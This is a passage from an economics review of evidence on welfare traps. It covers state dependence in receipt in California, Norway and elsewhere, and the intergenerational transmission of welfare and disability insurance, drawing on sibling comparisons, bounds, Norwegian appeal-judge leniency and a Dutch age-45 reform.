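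The model has a weakness at the start of the record. Most surveys begin in the middle of people's lives, so some people are already on welfare at the first interview, and they are not a random selection. Suppose 100 people have an 80 percent chance of receiving welfare in any year and another 100 have a 10 percent chance, whatever happened the year before, so there is no state dependence. In the first survey year 90 people are on welfare, 80 of them from the first group. The next year 72 percent of those 90 are on welfare again, but only 23 percent of the other 110 are. This gap of nearly 50 points comes entirely from who was on welfare when the survey started.

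Including α in the model corrects for this only if researchers let α be related to that first observation. If they assume that people who start on welfare have the same average α as people who don't, some of the effect of α is wrongly attributed to γ. In 1981, Heckman proposed adding a separate equation for the first observed period and estimating it together with the main one. The added equation contains the same α and can also use facts from before the survey began. Ayhan and Pelek used past unemployment and trouble paying bills.

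The econometrician Jeffrey Wooldridge suggested an easier method in 2005. He takes the first observation as given and treats it as a clue to α:

α = a₀ + a₁·y(1) + a₂·x̄ + remainder

where y(1) is receipt in the first observed period and x̄ is the average of the person's recorded circumstances over the survey. In practice, researchers just add first-period receipt and these averages to the model as extra variables.

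Ayhan and Pelek's estimate of γ doubled when they ignored the problem. They found an effect of 17 to 20 points with Wooldridge's method and about 22 with Heckman's. This rough agreement is reassuring, but the usual versions of both methods assume that unrecorded differences between people follow a bell curve and that bad luck in one period is unrelated to bad luck in the next.

### Matching welfare histories in California

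Chay and colleagues tested whether receipt prolongs itself without assuming that differences between families follow a bell curve. They used official monthly records for 62,040 Californian cases, each followed for four years from its entry on to AFDC. Their method compares families with the history 1100 (two months on welfare, then two off) to families with the history 1010 (alternating months on and off). Both start on welfare, end off it, and receive it for two months. If a family has the same chance p of receiving welfare every month, whether or not it received welfare the month before, the chance of either history is p²(1 − p)². This is true for every value of p, so the two histories should be equally common however p varies between families. If receipt last month does raise the chance of receipt this month, 1100 will be more common than 1010 by a factor of e^γ, where γ measures the strength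 of that effect.

The actual test used 32 months of each family's history. In one group, 3,146 families were on AFDC in the first month, off it in the last, and on it for a total of three months. The other two months on AFDC could fall in 435 different arrangements, only one of which puts all three months in a row. Without state dependence, about 7 of these families should have had that history, but 3,036 did. Across all the families, the estimate of γ was 5.84, which means being on AFDC last month multiplied the odds of being on it this month by about 340.

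This number is weak evidence of a trap because, as the econometrician Gary Chamberlain pointed out, such an effect gets closer to certainty as the interval gets shorter. A woman who is on welfare at noon will still be on it at one o'clock. Chay and colleagues therefore prefer his stricter test of whether anything before last month also matters. The test allows each family its own chance of coming on to welfare and its own chance of staying, and compares histories such as 101000 and 100100, where 1 is a month on welfare. These histories have the same first two months, the same last two and the same number of months on welfare, but in the first the family came back after one month away and in the second after two. If only last month counted, the two histories would be equally common.

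In monthly data, the history showing more dependence on the past appeared in about 66 percent of these matched comparisons, rather than the 50 percent expected if both histories were equally common. This corresponds to a second-order estimate of 0.648. When the researchers grouped the months into quarters, the estimate fell to 0.149, or 54 percent. With half-years, it was about zero.

The Californian result is better evidence than that from earlier American studies. Three of those studies concluded that lasting differences explained much of the persistence, but each had fewer than 1,000 recipients and very imprecise estimates. There are still reasons to be careful with the Californian result.

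The method cannot use families whose welfare status never changes. Both tests therefore exclude the 13,355 families, more than a fifth of the total, who were on AFDC in all 32 months. These are the people whom critics of welfare worry about most. The stricter test also requires families to have gone on and off AFDC at least twice, so the estimate depends heavily on those who cycle on and off.

Some causes of need also last for months without being permanent. Duncan and Hoffman report that 45 percent of AFDC spells began with a divorce or separation and that 35 percent ended with a marriage. A woman who claims from her divorce until she remarries a year later has twelve consecutive months of receipt, and the model can capture the effect of her being unmarried only through γ. Such temporary causes must account for a good part of the 5.84. Chay and colleagues argue that only very frequent changes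 could distort the stricter test, and they found that the number of young children changed in much the same way in the histories they compared. They could not check for illness or an unreliable partner.

Paperwork may be part of the explanation too. Moffitt describes "administrative churning", in which payments stop and start because of an error or a delay. If a family loses a month's benefit over a missing form and gets it back the next month, its history shows a 101 (on, off, on). Under the stricter test, that pattern can count as evidence that past receipt affects later receipt.

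### A month, a year and two years in Norway

Norway's main welfare payment, Social Economic Assistance, guarantees a minimum income to people who cannot support themselves, with no fixed time limit. *Time Aggregation and State Dependence in Welfare Receipt* (Bhuller, Brinch and Königs, 2016) uses official registers covering 30,899 people who turned 18 in January of a year between 1993 and 1998. Norwegians generally cannot claim before 18, so the registers show almost everyone's welfare history from the beginning, without relying on anyone's memory.

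They began by fitting the standard model to monthly data. It put the chance of receiving welfare at 14.0 percent for someone who had received it the month before and 1.4 percent for someone who hadn't, a gap of 12.6 percentage points. They then checked what the model implied over longer periods. When only the previous month matters, the effect of one month's receipt fades quickly. If everybody's gap were 12.6 points, it would shrink to 1.6 points after two months (0.126² = 0.016) and 0.2 points after three. After twelve months it would be effectively zero, as the fitted model predicted.

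Yet when the researchers fitted the same model to only each December's records, people who had received welfare the previous December were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be receiving it again. The yearly model had the same problem. It implied a gap of 1.5 points after two years, but the data for every second December gave 3.5. To check that the method itself wasn't causing the mismatch, the researchers simulated histories from the monthly model and fitted the yearly model to them. This showed no effect, as it should have. Past welfare receipt evidently predicts current receipt over a longer period than the standard model allows.

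Longer time units made the Californian estimates smaller, and the Norwegian result seems to be the opposite because the two studies compare different things. Chay and colleagues compare the effect of last month's receipt on this month's with the effect of the last half-year's receipt on this half-year's. One would expect the second effect to be weaker because more can happen in between. Norway's estimates also shrink when compared this way, from 12.6 points over a month to 4.9 over a year and 3.5 over two. Bhuller and colleagues keep the length of time the same. They compare the yearly model's estimate of the effect over one year with the estimate implied by the monthly model, and the yearly model's estimate is larger. The Californian estimates also fell because a family counted as being on AFDC in a half-year if it received anything in any of the six months, which hides most of the short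 breaks and quick returns that the stricter test depends on.

Bhuller and colleagues then built a model in which the chance of receiving welfare can depend on how long the current spell on or off welfare has lasted and how many spells came before it. The model also allows a person's lasting traits to affect starting welfare differently from staying on it. In this model, somebody who has just received welfare for the first time has a 37.3 percent chance of receiving it the next month, compared with 0.3 percent for somebody who has never received it. After twelve months, the chances are 6.3 and 1.3 percent, so the gap shrinks from 37 percentage points to 5.

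Most of the 37 points disappear because 63 percent of newcomers leave after a month. By the fifth month, a recipient is about 15 points more likely to stay another month than in the first. People who have just left are about 7 points more likely to return than after a year away. A single spell raises the monthly chance of going on welfare from 0.3 percent to about 1.1 percent, and this increase seems to be permanent. Further spells add very little to it.

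Even with the 5-point effect, more than nine in ten of these first-time recipients would not be on welfare a year later, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a short time on welfare makes people dependent. But their risk of being on welfare is nearly five times what it would otherwise have been. The true effect may also be larger, because the researchers' best model misses much of the persistence in the data. When they simulated welfare histories from that model and analysed them with a simpler one, they found a gap of 4.1 points between Decembers, while the same analysis of the real records gave 10.5. It is unclear whether the missing persistence comes from welfare itself or from troubles that last a year or two.

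### Comparing countries

Researchers have found state dependence nearly everywhere they have looked, but ranking countries by its estimated size would be a mistake because the estimates vary with how receipt is defined. When Bhuller and colleagues counted young Norwegians as recipients if they had received anything during the calendar year, instead of just in December, the estimated effect for the same people more than tripled.

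| Country | How researchers measured receipt | Effect of receipt a year earlier, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, ages 19 to 28 | In December only | 4.9 |
| Norway, ages 19 to 28 | At any time in the calendar year | 15.7 |
| Britain | At a yearly interview | 14.4 |
| Germany | At a yearly interview | 14.1 |
| Turkey | From a yearly household survey | 17 to 22 |

The Norwegian rows come from the standard model, and the British and German figures come from Ayhan and Pelek. Changing the definition in Norway made a bigger difference than the gap between Turkey and Germany. Sweden and Canada are even harder to compare, because the studies that Ayhan and Pelek list as finding considerable state dependence there counted anyone who received welfare at any time in the year. Under that definition, someone paid in December and again in January looks the same as someone paid twice, 22 months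 apart. Researchers who followed Swedish spells month by month also found that people became less likely to leave welfare the longer they stayed on it, and researchers in Germany found the same.

A yearly estimate can also mix people who stayed on welfare from one interview to the next with people who left and came back. Bhuller and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the British study, the estimate fell substantially once Cappellari and Jenkins removed people whose single spell covered both interviews. A good part of the British 14.4 points therefore reflects people who were slow to leave welfare.

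Turkey's benefits are small by European standards, so we would expect less state dependence there if generous payments were its main cause. Ayhan and Pelek blame the way the schemes are run. Turkey had no national rules for allocating benefits, which left a lot to officials' discretion, and monitoring was poor. An official who renews last year's list without checking it will create state dependence even if every recipient is looking for work.

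### Errors in the records

Many people fail to report welfare they have received, and others misremember when they received it. Surveys that ask people to recall the past year month by month produce an implausible number of changes at the "seam", where the period covered by one interview meets that covered by the next. Partly for this reason, Cappellari and Jenkins used only what people were receiving on the day of the interview instead of monthly histories. Even the Californian records have a mild version of the problem, with too many spells ending in December and starting again in January.

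Errors can push the estimates either way. If a recipient forgets a year of welfare in the middle of a long spell, the data show her leaving and returning, so receipt looks less persistent than it was. In monthly data, a false gap of one month looks like a quick return, which can inflate the result of the stricter Californian test. Someone who always denies receiving welfare looks like a person with a very low α. Survey dropout can also distort the estimates, and Ayhan and Pelek's was noticeably higher when they included people not followed for all four years. Registers avoid most of these problems, which is a reason to give the Norwegian figures more weight than the survey estimates, though the Norwegian figures cover only young adults.

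### What a real effect would not reveal

Even if the Norwegian estimate is exactly right, and having received welfare a year ago makes a person 5 percentage points more likely to receive it today, that figure is not necessarily the size of the welfare trap. It compares being on welfare with being off it, and people are usually off welfare because they have a job or live with someone who does. The woman with the bad back in the town whose mill closed was off welfare while she worked at the mill. If losing that job made her less employable, she would be more likely to need help a year later whether or not anyone had given her any. The model would still count this as an effect of past receipt.

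State dependence in receipt can come from a welfare trap or from the lasting damage done by whatever drove a person to claim, which is part of a poverty trap. Ayhan and Pelek controlled for health and employment, which helps separate the two. The Norwegian model includes the local unemployment rate but not whether the person had a job. Isolating the effect of welfare would require comparing recipients with non-recipients in the same trouble. Chay and colleagues say the ideal study would assign welfare at random and follow people afterwards. The randomised trials of work requirements and earnings supplements come closer to that.

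The Norwegian results give some hints about mechanisms. A first spell makes a return more likely, but later spells add little to that. This fits people learning how to claim or getting over the embarrassment, since both happen mainly the first time. It fits gradual damage to skills or character less well, because that should get worse with each spell. The chance of leaving also falls as a spell goes on, which fits fading skills, discouragement or wary employers about equally well. It could also fall because the people most able to leave do so first, if the model did not fully adjust for this.

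## Parents and children: correlations, sibling comparisons and bounds

The children of welfare recipients are much more likely than others to receive welfare as adults. In Norway, about 28 percent of people whose parents had lived on means-tested assistance had lived on it themselves by age 30, compared with about 6 percent of others. These rates follow from figures for 258,452 people in De Haan and Schreiner's 2018 working paper, *The Intergenerational Transmission of Welfare Dependency*. Researchers elsewhere have also found large gaps.

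| Country and benefit | What counts as receipt | Children of recipients | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, means-tested assistance | Main income for at least six months; parents when the child was 13–17, child at 18–30 | 28% | 6% |
| Norway, disability insurance | As above | 6% | 2% |
| Germany, means-tested benefits | Any receipt; parents when the child was 10–18, child at 25–29 | 29% | 10% |
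| Sweden, means-tested assistance | Any receipt; parents when the child was 9–19, child at 24 | 15% | 3% |
| South Australia, means-tested benefits | Any contact at all | 76% | 27% |

The German rates come from a household survey used in *Intergenerational Transmission of Welfare Benefit Receipt* (Feichtmayer and Riphahn, 2023), and the Swedish rates come from official registers used in *Is welfare dependency inherited?* (Edmark and Hanspers, 2011). The Australian rates are calculated from counts in *The Hospital Burden Associated With Intergenerational Contact With the Welfare System*. South Australia's gap is about four times Sweden's, but "any contact" is a very loose test. More than a quarter of the South Australians whose parents had no contact with means-tested welfare had contact themselves.

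American studies have mostly compared mothers with daughters. De Haan and Schreiner cite a 1992 study by John Antel, which estimated that having a mother on AFDC raised a daughter's chance of receiving it from 7 to 32 percent. Hartley, Lamarche and Ziliak (2026) note that most of this research looks at whether a family received welfare and ignores how long. That is a serious omission if long stays cause the harm. In Sweden, about 14 percent of children were on welfare at 24 if their parents had received it in up to half of the years studied, compared with 26 percent if their parents had received it in more than three-quarters.

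The gap shrinks when researchers compare children from similar families. In Germany it falls from 18.7 to 13.9 percentage points after they adjust for parents' education, immigration background, family size, region and similar characteristics. In Sweden it falls from 12.2 to 6.6 points. The Swedish adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because it includes how long the parents were out of work. If welfare kept them out of work, adjusting for that time removes part of the effect researchers are trying to isolate.

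It may also not go far enough. Edmark and Hanspers describe an earlier study of about 12,000 Swedes born in 1952, in which welfare receipt ran in families only when they had other troubles too, such as a father with a criminal record or a child who behaved badly at school.

### Comparing brothers and sisters

Comparing siblings can adjust for family troubles that nobody recorded. Suppose a family goes on welfare when the older daughter has already left home and the younger is 17. Both have the same parents and grew up in much the same home, but only the younger spent part of her youth on welfare. If growing up on welfare makes people more likely to claim it themselves, the younger sister should claim more often than the older one did at the same age.

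This comparison removes the effect of anything the siblings share that stays the same over time, such as their parents' schooling or lasting poor health. It doesn't remove the effect of changes in the family's circumstances. If the family went on welfare because the father fell ill, the younger daughter lived with his illness as well as the welfare. The comparison also doesn't remove the effect of differences between the siblings. A mother may have given up work and claimed welfare because one child was sickly, and that child may also need welfare as an adult because of the same illness.

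Edmark and Hanspers used pairs of Swedish siblings born eight years apart. In about 190 families, the parents received welfare when the younger child was 17 to 19 but had no record of receiving it before the older one turned 24. In several thousand other families, the parents received none in either period.

| Share on welfare at age 24 | Older sibling | Younger sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Parents received welfare when the younger was 17–19 | 24.6% | 14.0% |
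| Parents received none | 6.1% | 2.8% |

Younger siblings whose parents had gone on welfare were five times as likely to claim it themselves as younger siblings in other families (14.0 percent against 2.8 percent). But the older siblings in the welfare families had claimed at four times the usual rate before their parents went on welfare, so whatever put these families at risk was evidently there already. Younger siblings generally claimed less than older ones because the job market had improved, and the fall was larger in the welfare families (10.6 points, against 3.3). The simple sibling estimate of the effect of parents' welfare is therefore negative, at about −7 points. After further adjustments, the study's preferred estimate is −1.6.

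The older siblings' high rate could have another explanation. When a mill closes, young workers may lose their jobs a year or two before their fathers. The older child would then claim welfare before the parents, which would hide any effect of the parents' welfare on the younger child. The records also begin only in 1990, when the older siblings were at least 15, so some of these families could have been on welfare when the children were small. Edmark and Hanspers used other information about the parents to predict whether they had received welfare between 1985 and 1989, and found no sign that they had.

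Feichtmayer and Riphahn's sibling estimate for Germany is also close to zero, at −0.7 points. Neither study is precise enough to show that parents' welfare has no effect. The Swedish standard error is 6.0 points, so the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from about −13 to +10 points. That range includes the whole 9.4-point gap that remained among the younger siblings after adjusting for family background. The German range is about −16 to +14, which excludes the raw gap of 19.9 points in the sibling sample but not the adjusted gap of 13.2. The German sample contained 1,161 siblings, but only 103 of them, in 38 families, came from homes where one sibling had lived with parental welfare and another had not.

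Both studies also cover the wrong families for testing the strongest claims of welfare's critics. If parents draw welfare throughout their children's youth, all the siblings experience it and there is nothing to compare. The Californian tests of state dependence excluded families who never left AFDC for the same reason. In the published version of their study, Edmark and Hanspers (2015) say they may have found no effect because their comparison was restricted to short spells.

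### Using the order of events

Feichtmayer and Riphahn also tried a method that the economist Peter Gottschalk introduced in 1996. Welfare that parents receive when their child is in her early thirties cannot have caused her to claim in her late twenties. If it still predicts that she claimed, the link must come from something the family shares. Subtracting this link from the one between her claiming and her parents' welfare during her childhood should leave the effect of childhood exposure.

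In Germany, parents' welfare receipt during childhood raised the predicted chance that the child would later claim by 13.0 percentage points, and receipt after the child had turned 30 raised it by 31.8. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives −18.8 points, which implausibly implies that growing up on welfare makes people much less likely to claim. The method probably subtracts too much. Only 4 percent of the parents received any welfare in the later period, and they may have been the neediest. Some may have had help applying from a son or daughter who had already applied. When the researchers measured the share of years on welfare instead of whether the family ever received it, the estimated effect was about zero.

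In one list of eleven earlier studies from six countries, six found that parents' welfare receipt increased their children's, and five did not. Neither of the two studies that compared siblings found an effect, but most of those that used differences between places or statistical models of the whole process did. The results may therefore depend about as much on the method as on the country.

### Settling for a highest and a lowest figure

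Antel found the 25-point effect, and Levine and Zimmerman reached the opposite conclusion, using the same American survey. Both studies assumed that state welfare rules and local job markets during a girl's youth affected her later claims only through her mother's claims. That is doubtful, since a girl who grows up in a town with few jobs may still live there at 25. Another approach is to make weaker assumptions and accept a range as the answer, the ends of which economists call bounds.

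Suppose 1,000 children grow up in a town, 100 of them in families on welfare. As adults, 30 percent of those 100 claim welfare, and so do 10 percent of the other 900. The effect of parents' welfare on the 100 children's own claiming depends on what share of them would have claimed if their parents had received none, which nobody can observe. That share must be between 0 and 100 percent, so the average effect is between −70 and +30 percentage points.

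If we assume only that the 100 were at no less risk than the other children to begin with, then at least 10 percent of them would have claimed anyway. The effect can therefore be at most 20 points, which is the raw gap between the two groups.

The upper bound falls when the same assumption is applied to children from similar homes. Say 70 of the 100 have parents who left school early, and 20 percent of the other children with such parents claim. The remaining 30 have better-educated parents, and 5 percent of the other children like them claim. At least 15.5 percent of the 100 would then have claimed anyway (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 5), so the effect is at most 14.5 percentage points. If the recipients' children were also worse off in unrecorded ways, the true effect is smaller.

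Pepper (2000), in *The Intergenerational Transmission Of Welfare Receipt*, estimated bounds on the effect of parents' AFDC receipt on their daughters' later receipt. He found that the data alone could not show whether there was an effect, but that adding assumptions generally strengthened the case for one. In the result that De Haan and Schreiner identify as closest to their own, growing up in a home that received AFDC for three or four years, rather than not at all, is estimated to increase a daughter's chance of receiving it by between 8 and 57 percentage points. The sample was 310 black Americans raised by single parents. The lower bound of 8 points is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pepper assumed that more childhood years on welfare never reduce later claiming and that local unemployment in childhood has no direct effect on it.

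### The Norwegian ceilings

De Haan and Schreiner had far more data and dropped Pepper's assumption about unemployment. They allowed local unemployment and parents' education to affect children directly, and assumed only the direction of these effects: on average, the risk of claiming would be at least as high for children from places with more unemployment or with less educated parents. They also assumed that recipients' children were at least as much at risk as other children with similarly educated parents and similar local unemployment.

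Among parents on means-tested assistance, 71 percent had at most ten years of education, compared with 30 percent of other parents. Parents on assistance were also less than half as likely to be married, and they earned about $6,000 a year on average, compared with $53,000 for other parents.

| Percentage points | Disability insurance | Means-tested assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between recipients' children and others | 4.0 | 22.3 |
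| Highest possible average effect on recipients' children | 2.7 | 15.7 |
| Lowest, if the effect cannot be negative | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Lowest, without that assumption | −88.4 | −58.9 |

These figures are from the 2018 working paper. In the version published in the Economic Journal, De Haan and Schreiner (2025) likewise conclude that the ceilings are well below the raw gaps and that a substantial part of each gap is due to selection.

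If the upper bound on the effect of parents' receipt of means-tested assistance is right, at least 12 percent of recipients' children would have come to depend on it even if their parents had not. That is about twice the rate among other children. Family disadvantage therefore accounts for at least 30 percent of the gap between the two groups, and parents' welfare receipt could account for the rest.

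The ceiling also varies with the method used. The researchers grouped places into bands by unemployment rate in four different ways. Two of these put the ceiling for means-tested assistance at almost 20 points, not far below the raw gap of 22.3. Leaving out Norway's five largest municipalities lowered the ceiling to 13.6.

Assuming that an effect isn't negative would normally give a floor of zero, but comparing towns can raise it, here to 4.2 points. Suppose 14 percent of children from low-unemployment towns claim welfare, but only 12 percent of those from high-unemployment towns do. If parents' welfare never reduces claiming, no more than 12 percent of the children from high-unemployment towns would have claimed without it. Children from low-unemployment towns should be at no greater risk of claiming without it, so parents' welfare must account for at least 2 of their 14 points. If one in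 ten of them grew up on welfare, it raised those children's chance of claiming by an average of at least 20 points.

A lower bound above zero therefore depends on places where claiming differs from what would be expected, and there may be other reasons for the difference. Norwegian caseworkers decide who gets assistance and how much, so a town with low unemployment might have unexpectedly many claimants because its office is lenient.

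The assumption that the effect can't be negative is also disputable. De Haan and Schreiner defend it by saying that earlier studies found either positive effects or none that differed reliably from zero. But the effect would be negative if support in childhood makes people more self-reliant later, or if a few hard years on welfare put them off it. Readers who take these possibilities seriously should accept the upper bound but not the lower bound.

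Even with these doubts, the two programmes clearly differ in their effects. If neither effect is negative, the highest plausible effect for disability insurance is below the lowest for means-tested assistance. This could be because of the programmes themselves or the people on them. Disability insurance in Norway reaches nearly a tenth of working-age adults, from all parts of the income range, while families on means-tested assistance are much poorer.

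All these figures are averages over everyone whose parents received the benefit. A Norwegian study of disability appeals found an effect several times the upper bound for disability insurance, probably because it covered only marginal recipients, those whose award depended on which judge heard their appeal. De Haan and Schreiner infer from this difference that if welfare mainly affects the children of marginal recipients, stricter screening would remove most of the effect but do little for the children of people who would qualify under almost any rules.

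### What children might be learning

Sibling comparisons and bounds can't show whether recipients' children have lost the will to work or have just learned how to claim. More than 40 percent of people entitled to welfare in Germany don't claim it, so Feichtmayer and Riphahn accept that passing on the habit of claiming could be a good thing.

The child's age when the parents received welfare is weak evidence on whether children learn how to claim by watching their parents. If they do, welfare in the late teens should matter most, because the knowledge is fresh. The Swedish correlations fit this. After adjusting for family background, parents' welfare when a child was 17 to 19 went with a 9-point higher chance of claiming at 24, compared with about 3 points for welfare at younger ages. But family trouble when the child was 18 is also more likely than earlier trouble to persist when she is 24,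 which could produce the same pattern. In Germany the link was about as strong for welfare at ages 10 to 12 as at 16 to 18. Feichtmayer and Riphahn suggest that money troubles may do particular harm around the age of 10, when German schools sort children into tracks.

Schooling seems to explain part of the link. Adjusting for the child's own education shrinks the German gap by about a fifth. In *Pathways of Disadvantage*, an Australian study, Bubonya and Cobb-Clark (2021) could account for 32 percent of the link between parents' and children's welfare receipt, mostly through failure to finish high school. Teenagers in families on welfare moved house and changed schools more often, were suspended or expelled more often, and got less financial help from their parents. Attitudes to work and welfare explained only a modest share. According to the Life Course Centre, an Australian research centre,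 Bubonya and Cobb-Clark concluded that this conflicts with the idea that children absorb dependency through their parents' values.

This result is evidence against the cultural explanation but doesn't refute it. Two-thirds of the link remains unexplained, and a few survey questions may measure attitudes less well than school records measure dropping out. The result also doesn't show whether welfare or poverty disrupted the children's schooling.

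Another Australian study, *The intergenerational impact of reduced generosity in the social safety net* (2021), found that whether young people received benefits was more strongly linked to their parents' receipt of disability, caring and single-parent benefits than to their parents' receipt of unemployment benefits. If children mainly learned from their parents that work is optional, one would expect the link with unemployment benefits to be stronger, since people on those benefits are expected to work. The study concludes that parents' bad luck holds children back more than parents' choices do.

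## Natural experiments on children whose parents gained or lost support

Sometimes luck or an arbitrary rule decides which parents get support. This creates what economists call a natural experiment, in which researchers can compare children whose families were alike until then. It avoids a weakness of comparing siblings, because a father's sudden illness is as likely in families that got the money as in those that did not. The two clearest examples concern disability insurance. The evidence on welfare itself comes from American benefit levels and the 1996 reform, and relies on stronger assumptions.

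### The luck of the judge in Norway

Dahl, Kostøl and Mogstad (2014), in *Family Welfare Cultures*, tested whether a parent's disability insurance award makes adult children more likely to go on disability insurance themselves. They used differences between Norwegian appeal judges, some of whom allow far more appeals than others. The judges sit in Oslo and hear appeals from the whole country. Officials approve about three-quarters of claims at the first attempt, and about a quarter of those refused then appeal.

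The test works only if parents have no influence over which judge they get. Under the court's rules, department heads must draw lots to assign cases, without knowing what is in each one. In practice, cases go to the judges in turn, by date of arrival and the alphabetical order of the judges' surnames. Judges do not specialise in particular illnesses or regions, and they decide from written documents without meeting the applicant.

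Dahl and colleagues measured a judge's leniency by the share of other appeals the judge had allowed. They left out the parent's own case because a strong claim would otherwise make its judge look lenient. Judges allowed about 15 percent of appeals on average, with rates of about 9 percent near the strict end and 22 percent near the lenient end. Strict and lenient judges seem to have received similar cases. Age, work history and some diagnoses helped predict whether an appeal would succeed, but none of the 19 characteristics tested reliably predicted how lenient the judge would be.

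The main sample contained 14,722 parent-child pairs. The children were at least 18 when the judge decided the parent's appeal, and 25 on average. When a judge was 10 percentage points more lenient, about 9 more parents in every 100 won their appeals, and about 0.55 more children in every 100 went on disability insurance within five years. If judges affect the children only by allowing or refusing the parents' claims, an award to a parent raised the child's chance of going on disability insurance within five years by about 6 percentage points (0.55 divided by 9). After ten years the effect was 12 points.

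The five-year estimate is compatible with an effect of about 2 to 10 percentage points. Even the low end is large for these families, since the researchers calculate that only about 3 percent of the children would have gone on the benefit if the judge had refused the parent. In their later summary for Microeconomic Insights, they put that share at 1 percent.

Dividing one number by the other is valid only if lenient judges affect families only through their decisions. This is plausible because families see only the judge's decision, and lenient judges were neither faster nor slower than strict ones. The method also assumes that a lenient judge would allow every appeal that a strict judge would. Nobody can check this directly because only one judge hears each case, but lenient judges allowed more appeals in every group of families the researchers examined.

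About 75 percent of parents who lost an appeal eventually applied again, and 65 percent of those who reapplied succeeded, so roughly half of the losers got the benefit later. The study therefore compares winning an appeal with losing one, rather than receiving the benefit with never receiving it. For this reason, the 12-point difference probably understates the effect of the benefit itself, unless the refusal is what changes the children's minds.

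### What an award may teach

Parents' awards also seem to have lowered their children's chance of having a job five years later by about 14 percentage points, though the true figure could be from about 1 to 26. The estimates for full-time work and college degrees were negative but too imprecise to rely on.

All the parents in the study had applied and appealed, and they differed in whether they succeeded, so the children cannot simply have learned how to apply. Dahl and colleagues suggest that a parent's award makes children more confident that a claim will succeed, or less ashamed of making one. As evidence, they report that children whose parents had lenient judges were more likely to apply and more inclined to report the same type of disorder as the parent. They call this evidence only suggestive. Illnesses run in families, so almost anything that led more children to apply would also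 produce more applications for the parent's disorder.

A better clue is that the parents' awards had no effect on whether their children received means-tested assistance. The children seem to have learned something about one programme, because if an award had made them less willing to support themselves in general, some would probably have turned to other benefits too.

Awards had little, if any, effect on close neighbours, and the results for brothers, sisters and spouses were too imprecise to interpret. The neighbour result does not support the idea that disapproval of claiming fades as more people nearby claim, but it is a weak test because one extra award barely changes the share of a neighbourhood living on benefits.

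The study also does not establish whether the extra claims were a bad thing. An award to a parent might encourage a fairly healthy child to apply, or a refusal might discourage a sick child from claiming money they need. The fall in employment suggests that some of the children could have worked. Dahl and colleagues do not judge whether the insurance was worth its cost.

### Why the effect is larger than the ceiling for the average child

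The 12-point effect, estimated from judges' decisions, applies only to marginal recipients, and there are few of them. It can therefore be consistent with De Haan and Schreiner's upper bound of 2.7 points on the average effect of parents' disability insurance in the same country.

Suppose 1,000 people claim disability insurance. Officials approve 750 and refuse 250, of whom about 62 appeal. Dahl and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the children in their sample had a parent whose appeal would have succeeded before the most lenient judge and failed before the strictest. That share corresponds to about 16 of the 1,000 claimants. More than 70 percent of the children had a parent who would have lost before any judge. The study does not include the 750 people whose claims succeeded at once, who make up nearly all the recipients.

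If awards raised claiming by 12 points among the children of 2 percent of recipients and by 1 point among the rest, the average effect would be about 1.2 points, so both studies can be right. The ceiling also applies to benefits that parents received while their children were teenagers, whereas the children in the appeals study were already adults when the judge decided.

There are reasons to expect a larger effect among the children of marginal recipients. These recipients more often had conditions that doctors find hard to verify, such as back pain and mental illness. A daughter with a sore back learns much more about her own chances of an award when her father gets one for a sore back than when he gets one after a severe stroke. Dahl and colleagues add that the children of marginal recipients may be closer to qualifying.

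The estimate is useful to governments that want to tighten the rules, because doing so mostly affects marginal recipients. When the researchers simulated judges who were about 10 percent stricter, the children accounted for almost half of the fall in participation after ten years. The estimate would be a poor guide to the effects of abolishing the benefit, because most of the people affected would be much sicker than marginal recipients.

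### A birthday rule in the Netherlands

Dahl and Gielen (2020), in *Intergenerational Spillovers in Disability Insurance*, studied what happens when parents on disability insurance lose some of their benefits. By the late 1980s, 12 percent of eligible Dutch people were on disability insurance. The payment depended on how much earning power a claimant had lost, which officials calculated by comparing former earnings with the wages of jobs the claimant could still do. In 1993 the government told doctors to base their assessments on more objective diagnoses and officials to consider a wider range of jobs, including ones that did not match the claimant's education. These changes lowered many claimants' assessed degree of disability.

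Doctors re-examined existing recipients who were under 45 on 1 August 1993, while older recipients stayed under the old rules. The original cut-off was 50, but parliament exempted people aged 45 to 50 in November 1996. Dahl and Gielen used a regression discontinuity design, plotting the children's outcomes against their parents' ages on 1 August 1993 and measuring the jump at 45.

Parents could hardly change their dates of birth, and the number of parents in the data did not jump at the age-45 cutoff. Two of 16 background characteristics differed between parents on either side of it, not much more than would be expected by chance.

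The stricter rules cut parents' benefits by about €1,300 a year, or 13 percent, and made them 5.4 percentage points more likely to have left the programme by 1999. These parents had been on disability insurance for an average of about seven and a half years, yet many could still work. Higher earnings made up about 60 percent of the loss, and other benefits about 30 percent at first.

The 116,356 children were about 16 on average at the time of the reform. By 2014, when their average age was 37, about 10 percent had been on disability insurance at some point. The stricter rules for parents lowered that share by 1.1 percentage points. The children also earned about €7,200 more in total, or 2 percent, and did not use other benefits more. They had 0.12 more years of schooling, and the share who finished upper secondary school rose by 2.2 percentage points. Their chance of going to prison fell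 by 18 percent.

NBER's *Intergenerational Effects of Disability Insurance Receipt* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that each €1,000 cut from parents' benefits raised their children's earnings by about €5,700. This figure seems to compare one year's cut with many years of the children's earnings, which would exaggerate the return.

These results count against the claim that cutting parents' benefits must harm their children. But the reform was a weak test of the effects of poverty, because the parents' total income changed little at first and fell only later. Dahl and Gielen stress that the people affected had marginal disabilities and could do a good deal of work. Children might have fared very differently in families with no other income to replace the lost benefits.

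It is also unclear what the children learned. Dahl and Gielen think the children may have had a working parent as an example, or a happier home. They also suggest that the children may have concluded that they could not rely on the government. A young person who stays at school for that reason is preparing for a less secure future, and may not have a stronger work ethic.

### American mothers and daughters

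Both of these studies concern disability insurance, so neither shows what happens to children who grow up on means-tested welfare. Hartley and colleagues studied means-tested welfare by following 2,961 daughters in the same American survey that Bane and Ellwood used. They tested whether a mother's receipt of AFDC, or of TANF after 1996, made her daughter more likely to receive it as an adult, and whether the welfare reforms of the 1990s changed this.

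AFDC was not randomly assigned, so researchers needed an instrument, meaning something that affects whether mothers claim but has no other influence on their daughters. They used the largest benefit that the mother's state paid while the daughter was 12 to 18, whereas the Norwegian study used the judge's leniency.

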